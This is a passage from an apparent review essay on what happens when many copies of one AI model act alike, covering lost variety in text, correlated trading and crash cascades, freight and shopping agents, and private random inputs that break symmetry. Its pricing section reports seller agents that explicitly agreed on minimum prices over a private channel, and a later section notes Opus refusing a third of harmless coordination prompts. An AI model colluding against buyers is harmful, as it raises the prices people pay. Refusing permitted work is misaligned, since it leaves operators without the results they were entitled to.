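The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the larger finished models than in the smaller base models. An increase of that size would take a topic from 30% of answers to 95%. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems came up less often. So did nuclear energy, although a separate group of newer commercial models mentioned it often. Answers about poverty and homelessness changed in a similar way, with more mentions of retraining and universal basic income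 and fewer of reforms to renting and pensions.

The prompts may exaggerate the narrowing. They typically asked for the best or most promising solution in a single sentence, which left little room for a second idea. A base model is also a poor guide to what an answer should contain, because it imitates text of every quality. For a shared collection, it matters most that the models' answers shifted in the same direction. If one developer's model had dropped economic reform and another's had dropped solar power, readers could still have found both.

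### A flood of text and a loss of variety

AI can also change a collection just by adding to it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 using two AI-text detectors, and corrected for their errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, and the share was growing by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs, and 11.6% on the best connected sites, which people are more likely to reach by following links.

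These figures measure how much AI text there is, not how varied it is. Suppose a collection holds 100 texts with 100 different ideas, and AI systems add 900 more. If all 900 express the same idea, a reader who picks ten texts at random will find about two ideas. If the 900 express 900 different ideas, the reader will find ten. In both cases, only about one of the ten texts will be an original. The amount of AI text makes the originals hard to find, while its sameness reduces the number of ideas the reader finds from ten to two. Visokay and colleagues' data can't show which of the two cases the web resembles more.

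### Model collapse

The web is also the largest source of training text for language models. Model collapse is the loss of variety, starting with rare content, that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. Peter and colleagues cite research in which training on such output made models less diverse, and evidence that models make their users' writing more alike. Together, these effects could create a feedback loop.

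Whether variety collapses depends on what happens to the older text. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain idea, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea. If the next model trains only on the new texts, it can't learn the idea, and neither can any model after it. Let D be the chance that two randomly chosen texts express different ideas. If each generation trains only on n texts from the previous one, then on average

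D after t generations = D at the start × (1 − 1/n)^t

This falls towards zero, though slowly if n is large. If each new batch of n texts is instead added to all the earlier ones, every batch is a smaller part of the whole and lowers D by less than the last. However many batches follow, D falls by only about 0.64/n in total, or less than 0.1% when n is 1,000. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that proposes accumulating human and model-written text as a remedy.

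Accumulation works this well only if models reproduce the proportions in their training text, but finished chatbots tend to exaggerate them. Suppose 60% of human writers prefer one answer to another, and each model squares the odds it finds in its training text. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the preferred answer's share grows from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Keeping the old text only delays this growth, because human writing makes up less and less of the total.

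A steady supply of new human writing stops this narrowing. If it makes up half of every generation's training text, the preferred answer's share of that text settles at 75%. The model then gives this answer 90% of the time and human writers give it 60% of the time, so an even mix of the two stays at 75%.

Model collapse therefore requires that model output replace human text, or that models exaggerate what they learn and too little new human text arrives to offset it. Model output has not fully replaced human text on the web, where about three-quarters of pages still contain no AI text, and developers can keep copies of older pages. Exaggeration is harder to rule out because preference training causes it, and new human text offsets it less if people's own writing and code have already moved towards the choices models make most often. The use of 42 as a seed may be an early case. AI assistants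 presumably learned it from human programmers and have since helped make it nearly universal, so the next models will be trained on recent code that contains few alternatives.

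## Crowding in financial and product markets

A repeated trade moves the price for whoever trades next, unlike a repeated story, which leaves earlier stories unchanged. In a 2023 speech that Ballestero and colleagues quote, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could make finance more fragile if traders were all "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator".

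Suppose 1,000 agents each decide whether to buy or sell one share in a company after reading a news report. If they judge the report independently and each is equally likely to buy or sell, about 500 buy and 500 sell. They trade mostly with one another, typically leaving about 30 shares for outsiders to buy or supply. If all 1,000 are copies of the same agent and read the report as bad news, they all sell, and outsiders will buy the 1,000 shares only at a lower price.

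The fall can then set off more selling, because many investors follow rules that tell them to sell once losses or price swings pass a limit. Let κ be the further fall that these sales cause for each percentage point the price has already dropped. If κ is 0.5, a 2% fall causes another 1%, which causes another 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%. In general,

Total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

At κ = 0.8 the total is five times the initial fall, and at κ = 1 each round of selling triggers another without limit. The formula comes from *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which models wealth management by AI agents. κ grows with the share of the market that the agents manage, the fraction of that money under a selling rule, and the effect of each sale on the price. Shared views among the agents can therefore start the selling, and shared rules can continue it.

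### Errors that do not average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, concentrate on shared views. They split each trader's order into two parts:

Order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how hard. The remainder is everything else that influences the order, such as a recent trend or a shortage of cash. If N traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

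Variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows, but the second does not depend on N. The second term therefore sets a floor, of the same kind that limits a majority vote among copies.

Ross and colleagues measured the floor by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between different models. At those values, increasing the number of traders from ten to a million lowers the variance only from about 0.011 to 0.010. Copies of one model would presumably be more strongly correlated.

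The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, but this finding rests on only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, though this evidence is weak because at most four of the 21 pairs shared a developer. A remainder is also not necessarily a mistake, since two competent traders may both react to an analyst's opinion because it is informative.

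Even if capability raises the correlation, the risk could rise or fall, because the floor is the product of ρ and σ². Suppose a weak model has a correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, so its floor is 0.008. A stronger model with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02 has a higher floor, 0.010. If the stronger model's variance were 0.01 instead, its floor would be 0.005, lower than the weak model's.

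The part of each order that responds to a wrong price also matters. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. They mixed language-model traders with *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. The price followed the true value more closely when there were more language-model traders. When every trader sees that a share is 20 dollars too cheap, agreement helps because they all buy and the error soon disappears. With no noise traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.10 for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed smaller orders in response to the same gap.

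The result reversed when the agents also read false commentary. In every round, all of them saw eight comments claiming that the true value was 25–30% below the displayed fair value. If the fair value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that believes the comments values the share at 84–90 and sells when it should buy. With only language-model traders in the market, the price error was five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was generic, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

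This experiment shows the danger of a shared source of information more clearly than the danger of a shared model. Every agent read comments recommending that it trade on the lower estimate, and agents built on different models would also have sold if they had believed them. Ross and colleagues treat such commentary as a shock to all agents regardless of model. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, they would have to show the same comments to agents built on different models, or different comments to copies of one model.

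### Shared views and shared rules in managed wealth

Kohli's model includes both views and rules. Each simulated agent manages one client's money. Every day it has a view on 20 stocks, checks the client's risk and trades if necessary. The agents follow formulas and don't run on a language model, but Kohli based the numbers on real data where possible. The stock returns come from large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and the correlation between models comes from Ross and colleagues. The market shares come from chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market.

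The correlation between two agents' views is

ρ = (1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)

where h is the part of a view that reflects the individual client, c is the part of the rest that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The effective number of agents can't exceed 1/ρ, so millions of clients' agents have views that vary like those of about two independent investors. Kohli calls this the monoculture floor. Splitting the clients evenly among a vast number of providers would raise the figure only to 3.5, because the providers' models still agree with one another.

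In Kohli's model, the concentration of providers made almost no difference to swings in the whole market, although one would expect violent swings to become more common as one provider came to dominate and left fewer independent views. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trades that the market would exceed only 1% of the time. It rose from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at 15%. The fall grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share because the model assumes that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The same assumption makes κ shrink as selling builds up, so the cascades die out.

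Kohli then changed the agents in several ways, with 5% of the market under their management. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% ± 3 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| A cap on the agents' total daily trading | −35% ± 4 |
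| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% ± 6 |
| The last three together | −63% ± 4 |

Varied views don't help because the agents' views in this model are mostly about which stocks to prefer. An agent that likes one stock sells another to buy it. If all agents like the same stock, they crowd into it, but the market as a whole stays about level. The market falls when agents reduce their total holdings together, which the risk rules make them do. Half the agents sell when volatility passes a target, and 30% halve their holdings once the client has lost 15%. All of them estimate volatility the same way, so those with a volatility target tend to sell on the same days.

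The most effective single change in the table also adds diversity, but to the agents' rules instead of their views. Varying the settings reduced the fall by 65% when every agent had a volatility target, but had no clear effect when every agent had a loss limit, because clients with different portfolios already reach their limits at different times. Slower trading worked better with loss limits, reducing the fall by 34%.

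The agents' speed adds to the problem. Kohli compared them with older automated advisers that also had identical views but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The always-on agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. Staggered reviews spread out the advisers' trades, much as jitter spreads out requests to a server.

These results hold only for views about individual stocks, not for a shared view of the whole market. When Kohli made every provider's models too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.22%. It fell by 1.05% when only the dominant provider's models were affected, and by 0.19% when the error hit one of ten equal providers. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake, but not from a mistake they all make. Kohli also recommends a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the evidence for this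 is weak. Moving to ten equal providers reduced such crowding by at most 5%, and in three of the four measurements the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Kohli replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, in which these stocks lost about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low 1.5 points shallower because they had sold early and begun to buy again before the bottom. The model leaves out traders who watch for forced selling. Such traders might soften a crash by buying from the agents, or worsen it by selling ahead of them.

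### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Because researchers cannot switch off a popular model themselves, they can use outages to study its effect on the stock market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 ChatGPT outages that fell within US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. It covered 2,340 stocks and identified trades by retail investors, who are individuals trading their own money.

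Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to trade. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages and 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, and company-specific volatility was 12.1% lower.

Fewer trades alone would probably not lower volatility this much. If retail trading were the only source of market-wide volatility and stayed equally correlated, a 5.6% drop in volume would lower volatility by about 6%, or 11% if measured as a variance. The larger observed fall fits He's conclusion that ChatGPT makes investors' views more alike, but it is surprisingly large for a change in the habits of some retail investors. All the stocks in an outage share the same market conditions, so the study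 has only 21 independent events, and a few unusually calm afternoons could have influenced the result.

The gap between retail buying and selling fits the theory less well. If ChatGPT pushed investors to the same side of the market, this gap should shrink during outages. It did not change significantly, though it varied more from one interval to the next.

Later price movements are the study's evidence on whether the shared views were wrong. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling preceded lower prices over the next 15 minutes and higher prices three days later, as one would expect if sellers had overreacted. This pattern disappeared during outages, although many of the differences are only weakly significant. The study had no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it.

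Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied ChatGPT outages before Vince Chong of Singapore Management University did, and they too found less trading and smaller price swings during outages. They interpreted this as a loss of informed trading, and found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. Both accounts could be partly true, because ChatGPT could help many investors understand a company's news and still lead them to overreact together when there is little news. Chong found weaker signs of overreaction for companies with more recent news.

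Evidence from cryptocurrency markets is mixed. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI produces a monoculture in these markets. *AIDA* (2026), a register of AI outages, shows why such effects may be hard to detect in automated trading. During outages, people released less new trading code, but bots already running carried on as before on both blockchains in the study. These bots apparently don't need a language model to make each trade. A shared model could still make them alike by writing their code, and an hour-long outage would not reveal this.

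### Trading alike without herding

He calls the effect "GenAI-induced herding", but herding usually means ignoring one's own information to follow other people, and AI agents may do this less than people do. In herding experiments, they have relied mainly on private information rather than market trends, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow others when that was the best choice.

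This is reassuring only if the agents' private information differs. Copies with the same information can trade alike without following anyone. Stability also requires sound reasoning, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that the agents' reasoning often has familiar human faults. In a simulated market, language-model agents expected recent price trends to continue. They also showed the *disposition effect*, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. They acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. As in classic experiments on bubbles among human traders, prices tended to rise after bids exceeded offers. Kohli cites a 2024 study in which language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts.

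An agent that expects every price rise to continue will buy into a bubble even if it ignores what other traders do. If its copies share that expectation, a bubble can form without herding.

### Fifty shippers, twenty carriers

The effects of copies all making the same choice are easier to see in markets for goods and services. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers each needed a truck every day for 30 days. Each shipper's language-model agent saw a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings and sizes, and ranked three of them. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room, or went undelivered if all three were full. The 20 carriers together had room for 1.3 times the expected demand.

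A carrier's price went up when it had to turn loads away and down when it had space:

New price = old price × (1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1))

A carrier with requests for five times its capacity would therefore raise its price by 40% overnight, up to a fixed ceiling.

On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices in the standard runs, depending on which carriers the researchers had generated. The agents had no history and could not see one another's choices, so this was not herding either. Given the same carriers, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite, the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. Human shippers might well have preferred it too, but the experiment had no human group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the crowding came from the models and how much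 from one carrier being a good deal.

Crowding then eased. In the standard runs, which used GPT-5.4 mini and showed every agent all 20 carriers, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on day one to about 42% at the end of the month. Random choice would give 18%. In one run, the favourite carrier's price reached the ceiling within 13 days, and that carrier's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%.

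Either full trucks or rising prices could have caused this, so Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes to half and then a fifth of the normal rate. The favourite lost customers more slowly but ended the month with a similar share, 15–17%. Rejections alone could therefore spread the demand, and prices mostly determined how quickly it spread. Rejected shippers also tried new carriers. One with a reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, won 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. But as demand spread, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and shippers' gains from trade halved.

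For comparison, the researchers replaced the agents with a fixed scoring formula that all 50 shippers used. When shippers could see all 20 carriers, the formula delivered only 23% of loads because it kept sending everyone to much the same carriers. The language-model agents delivered around 90%. Some were told to put cost first and others reliability or capacity, and they responded to prices and to their own failed shipments. In the last week of one run, shippers who put cost first paid an average of 0.50, and those who put reliability first paid 1.48.

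### What the platform shows

The length of the list also affected crowding. When each agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer carriers, the top three ended the month with 26–31% of GPT agents' first choices. Their share was 40% with 15 carriers and 43% with all 20. Shorter lists reduce crowding mainly because fewer agents see the favourite. With three carriers on each list, only 15% of agents can see it on any day. Among Gemini agents, the top three's share reached 51% with the full list, while among Claude agents it stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length.

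Three of the four changes that Ezaki and colleagues made to the standard market had no clear effect: keeping the list in a fixed order, showing how popular each carrier was, and dividing the shippers among the three companies' models. Mixing the models lowered the top three carriers' share from 46% to 41%, but with only five runs, that difference could be due to chance. Mixing could hardly have had much effect on the first day, since all three models chose the same carrier most often.

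The fourth change was to show how much room each carrier had left that day. This reduced the top three's share to 29% and raised shippers' gains from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. The combined gain to shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, because loads that would have failed now reached their destinations.

On the two simulated roads, by contrast, telling everyone about congestion could keep a jam in place, because every driver received the same report about yesterday and chose at the same time. The shippers chose one after another, and the figures changed after each booking, so the fiftieth agent could see what the first 49 had left. With live capacity figures, copies of the same agent get different information when they need to make different choices.

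The simulation is simpler than real freight. Carriers set prices by formula, and their reliability affected only their reviews, not the deliveries. All the agents used the same prompt apart from their priorities, whereas real companies would design their agents separately, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the crowding on day one as an upper limit.

### Shopping agents and sudden shifts in demand

A shopping agent usually picks one product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) studies these choices in a mock online shop called ACES. The agent looks at the shop's pages as a customer would, and the researchers randomly vary what it sees. If the agent buys a product more often when only one feature changes, that change must be the cause.

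The agents tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products, and the products they favoured could change when a developer updated the model. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes similar findings elsewhere, where agents showed systematic biases and their choices depended on which model the shopper used.

The second result may be harder for sellers to cope with than the first. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 kettles a day, and copies of one model buy 6,000 of them. People choose kettle A 20% of the time, and the copies choose it 80% of the time, so it sells 5,600 a day. After an update, the copies choose it only 5% of the time, though neither the kettles nor the customers' preferences have changed. Its sales fall overnight to 1,100, while another kettle may sell out.

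People's tastes also change, but rarely all at once. If a product stays popular, its maker has time to build up stock, but a sudden shift in demand leaves one seller with unsold goods and another with too few.

Every buyer can get a product without limited stock, such as software, so the harm would come from rivals leaving the market because the copies never choose them.

### Matching prices to the penny

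Sellers can also be copies of one another. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a *Bertrand game*, a standard model of price competition in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. All the agents paid the same wholesale price (10 in the example Anthropic quotes), and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit.

Suppose eight sellers all charge 15 and share 80 sales, so that each earns 50 per round. A seller that charged 14.99 would win all 80 customers and earn about 399. Its rivals would have the same temptation, so in a single round the price should fall almost to 10. In a repeated game, fear of retaliation can hold it up. If the others would respond to any cut by selling at cost forever, and each seller values the next round at δ times the present one, a high price can last when

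δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where n is the number of sellers. The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so a high price should be harder to sustain in a larger group.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

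In the first case, the messages show an agreement. In the second, matching prices alone prove little, because sellers with the same costs should also end up with the same price under fierce competition. The price level matters more, since customers get a good deal if every seller charges 10.01 but not if every seller charges 15. Anthropic doesn't report the price level in the games without messages.

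A high uniform price has several possible causes. Copies may calculate the same price from the same facts, in which case their prices would match even if they couldn't see the price board. They may copy the prices they see. Or each may keep its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Hiding the board would test the first explanation. To test for tacit collusion, researchers could replace one copy with a program that undercuts the rest for a few rounds. If the others cut their prices sharply in response, then restore the old price once the program stops, they are probably colluding tacitly.

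Copies could also keep prices high without any threat. An agent that expects its copies to make the same decision has no reason to undercut them, since they would all cut prices at once and still share the customers equally. But identical agents don't reliably cooperate, as the simultaneous betrayals in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma showed.

Other studies have found high profits without an explicit plan. Ezaki and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which language-model sellers reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Fortune (2025) reported on a Wharton School study in which trading bots settled into cautious strategies and stopped competing, a result that resembled a cartel. All the bots were making money, so none had an incentive to change.

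Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers have an agreement or think alike, but the two cases need different remedies. Closing a private channel between sellers can stop them from negotiating a minimum price, but it doesn't stop copies of the same agent from separately working out the same price.

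## Giving each copy a private input

Suppose two copies of a model start work on the same project, and one should write the code while the other writes the tests, but it doesn't matter which does which. If they have the same instructions and always respond to them in the same way, both will choose the same task. More careful thought won't help, because any reason one copy finds for switching tasks applies equally to the other. Identical agents can take different roles only after something makes them differ, which computer scientists call *symmetry breaking*.

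Chance can do it. If each copy independently picks the code with probability p, then

Chance that they pick different jobs = 2p(1 − p)

This chance is never more than one half, and it is only 9.5% if the model picks the code 95% of the time. The odds get worse with more roles. Nine copies that each pick one of nine roles, with equal odds for each, will fill all nine about once in a thousand attempts.

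Copies that collide can try again, and the collision may separate them. A server that admits requests by lottery gives winners and losers different histories, but the losers still resemble one another. In one test by Ezaki and colleagues, 16 agents saw each server's request counts and moved back and forth between servers together, and jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average. With the counts hidden, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds. The counts were accurate, but all the agents saw the same ones and reacted in the same way.

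A private input is information, such as a random number, that differs from one copy to the next. Jitter, for example, gives each copy of an ordinary client program a random wait time. The program uses that number as its programmer specified, but a language model given a number in its prompt may misread or ignore it.

### Nine jobs and two servers

In Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiment, one server recovered before the status report showed it. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then had room for six jobs a round, while server B always had room for two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable in the last round. Each agent was instructed to finish its own job, and none had a goal for the group.

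The agents first had to discover that A was working again. To test whether they would, the researchers scripted two rounds in which every agent went to B, then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose freely. Agents whose instructions didn't explain how A might recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, 99% of the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A, compared with 58% of those running on GPT-6 Luna. But Haiku groups completed only 6.1 of a possible eight jobs that round, while Luna groups completed 7.5 because their agents used both servers.

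For the main test, the researchers scripted three rounds, which left nine agents with identical histories and one last decision. The prompt included a record of a successful request to A in the previous round and explained that A would stay up once it had recovered. All nine agents therefore had good evidence that A was available. If m of them choose A and b choose B,

Jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

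This gives six jobs if all nine agents choose A, and eight if seven choose A and two choose B. The table shows the outcomes behind the optimised independent benchmark of 7.40 jobs, in which each agent chooses A with a probability of about 0.74.

| Agents choosing A | Jobs completed | Chance when each picks A with probability 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 7 | 21% |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | 54% |
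| 5 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 or fewer | 6 or fewer | 6% |

Even at the ideal probability, a group finishes all eight only a little more than half the time.

An agent also has a selfish reason to choose differently from the others. If the other eight choose A, joining them gives it a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job, while B would be certain to accept it. Self-interested agents who knew all the numbers would each end up choosing A with probability 0.81, and together they would complete 7.29 jobs on average, so self-interest would reduce the group's output very little here.

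Telling the agents that only nine of them remained made little difference overall, so not knowing this doesn't seem to explain why they failed to spread out. Haiku agents chose A every time, whether or not they were told. Among Luna agents, telling them raised the share choosing A from 71% to 92% when the status report was short, and lowered it from 100% to 80% when the report was long.

The agents also weren't imitating one another, since none could see the others' choices. Ezaki and colleagues tested whether shared probabilities were enough to explain the results. They measured how often each choice occurred in 11 groups and used those rates to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its members chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average prediction differed from the average result by only 0.056 jobs.

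The crowding appeared in larger models too. In a comparison of five models with 24 groups each, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs per group. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost work by sending too many requests to the smaller server (147 of 216), and completed 4.88 jobs per group. The record of A's success still helped some groups, since Sol groups completed only 2.12 jobs without it.

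### The same numbers in different groups

Ezaki and colleagues compared groups whose members all saw the same unexplained number with groups whose members saw different ones. Both arrangements used the same 24 random numbers between 0 and 1, nine times each, so the full set of 216 prompts was identical. The arrangements differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
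|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Gemini's overall rate of choosing A, like Sol's, barely changed between the last two columns. Its agents chose A 142 times with shared numbers and 144 times with different ones.

With shared numbers, Sol's overall rate of choosing A was 74%, which is the ideal rate for independent agents. But the variation was between groups, where it was useless. In 17 of the 24 groups everyone chose A, and in the other seven most agents chose B, so those groups completed only two to four jobs. If whole groups had always moved together at that rate, they would have averaged

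0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 = 4.96 jobs

which is close to the 5.12 they actually completed. With different numbers, nine Sol groups and 13 Gemini groups completed all eight jobs. With shared numbers, no Sol group and only one Gemini group did.

Sol did worse with a shared number than with no number. A developer who adds one random value to a prompt and sends that prompt to every copy could therefore make the crowding worse.

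In another test, none of the 150 Sol agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with a higher number did. The cutoff is close to A's 75% share of the two servers' combined capacity, but Ezaki and colleagues haven't tested whether it changes when the capacities do.

Gemini's agents mostly chose B when they had no number. When they had one, they mostly chose A, whether or not the rest of the group had the same number. That shift went along with a small gain, from 5.04 jobs to 5.50. Giving agents in the same group different numbers raised this further to 7.25.

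### Models that ignored the number

The private number had no effect on Haiku, whose agents chose A in every condition. Only four of 216 Luna agents chose B when their numbers differed, too few to count as a clear effect. Both models ran with little or no reasoning, which may be why they didn't use the number, but Gemini also ran with minimal reasoning and benefited greatly. Each model therefore has to be tested to see whether it will use a private input.

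Adding a private number to the prompt had an unwanted effect on Opus, which refused 72 of 216 requests with the number and four without it. The simulation treated a refusal as a decision to wait. Opus groups completed 5.71 jobs with the number, only slightly fewer than the six they completed without it. The total may have stayed close to six because a third of the agents refused, which left about six active agents per group, and A had room for six.

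If a model doesn't know what to do with a number, it can be given a rule. Ezaki and colleagues tried a partial rule in which agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest could choose freely. The cutoff matches B's capacity, which is two of the nine jobs. The rule worked well for Haiku. Agents that were free to choose still went to A, and average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.33.

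The same rule reduced Luna's completions from 6.25 to 5.25. Of the 87 Luna agents the rule left free to choose, 47 went to B, which already had enough requests from the agents assigned to it, while A had unused places. The rule's author had assumed that free agents would keep choosing A, but the rule's wording changed their choices too.

A complete rule assigned the remaining agents to A. Sol and Haiku agents followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above the theoretical 7.40 because the numbers drawn happened to be favourable. Luna agents did no better than with the partial rule.

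Even when every agent obeys perfectly, the group falls short of eight jobs because independent random numbers don't always put the right number of agents below the cutoff. Sometimes four fall below it, and sometimes none do. Evenly spaced numbers would fix this. Suppose nine agents receive numbers exactly one ninth apart, starting from a random point, and everyone above 0.7 goes to B. Two or three agents will always go there, so the group will always complete eight jobs. However, someone must then know how many agents there are and hand out the numbers, whereas an agent can draw an independent number by itself.

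### When crowding costs nothing

Private inputs are worth adding only where crowding does damage. Luna groups, like Haiku groups, lost nothing when there were only six jobs or when the agents had a second round to finish.

Reducing A's capacity from six to three meant that nine agents could complete at most five jobs, or three if they all chose A. Without the record of A's success, 36% of Luna agents chose A and their groups completed 4.71 jobs on average, close to the maximum. With the record, 91% chose A and the average fell to 3.75, even though the record was true and each agent responded sensibly to it.

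These response rates can change over time. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one condition with the same prompts on different dates, the share of Luna agents choosing A without the record ranged from 27% to 52%. An operator who adjusts a cutoff to a model's behaviour in one week may therefore need to adjust it again later.

### Identifiers as accidental private inputs

Many prompts already contain something that could make the copies act differently, such as an identifier for the agent or for the record it is working on. Reasoning models may use it even if nobody intended them to. Ezaki and colleagues asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target participation rate of one third. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly took part if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range.

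Before testing groups, the researchers checked whether single agents used this cutoff or took part if the number was divisible by three. They chose 64 identifiers so that the two rules gave the same answer for half of them. Another Gemini Flash model also mostly behaved as if it were using the cutoff, GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards divisibility, and Luna mixed the two. The researchers also tested three models with reasoning turned off, and in that setting they followed neither rule.

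A group's loss was the squared gap between its participation and the target. For four agents that each take part with probability one third,

Average loss = (⅓ × ⅔ / 4)(1 + 3ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their choices. Independent agents should lose 0.056 and perfectly correlated agents 0.222. When each agent had its own random identifier, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash groups lost between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents in a group had the same identifier, the losses were 0.21 and 0.19, close to the figure for perfect correlation. The agents would have done better if none had ever taken part, which costs 0.111.

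Identical prompts alone did not cause this. About nine in ten Sol groups were unanimous when their prompts shared an identifier, but only 39% were when the prompts had none, not far from the 33% expected by chance. Without an identifier, two Sol copies could reason their way to different answers by chance. A shared identifier removed that variation by giving them the same basis for their decision. The same comparison can't be made for Gemini because its agents always had an identifier.

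Giving every agent a different identifier doesn't always solve the problem. Many databases use identifiers that begin with their creation time in milliseconds since 1970. The time field covers about 8,900 years, so any identifier created in 2026 falls in the lowest 1% of the range. When four agents received distinct identifiers created in the same millisecond, 95% of Sol agents and 93% of Gemini agents took part instead of a third. Their losses were nearly seven times those of independent agents. The identifiers differed only in their later digits, which hardly affected the result.

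An operator can spot the timestamp problem immediately from the average participation rate, but not the effect of a shared identifier. To detect that effect, the operator would have to check how often members of the same group make the same choice.

Simple counters also failed. When the four agents were numbered 1 to 4, Sol agents with those numbers took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively. The safest private input in this experiment was the one that needed the least interpretation, a random number between 0 and 1. In all 768 decisions by Sol, Gemini and Luna agents, an agent took part exactly when its number was below one third.

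### Telling agents to choose at random

The original prompt did not ask the agents to randomise. In a later test, the prompt told each agent to take part with probability one third, "at random and independently of the other agents". Without an identifier, Sol agents took part in only 3% of cases and Gemini agents in none. The models evidently needed a source of randomness as well as an instruction to randomise.

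The instruction only partly removed the effect of a shared identifier. Most groups that shared one were still unanimous. Sharing an identifier added 0.12 to Sol's loss and 0.06 to Gemini's, down from 0.17 for both without the instruction.

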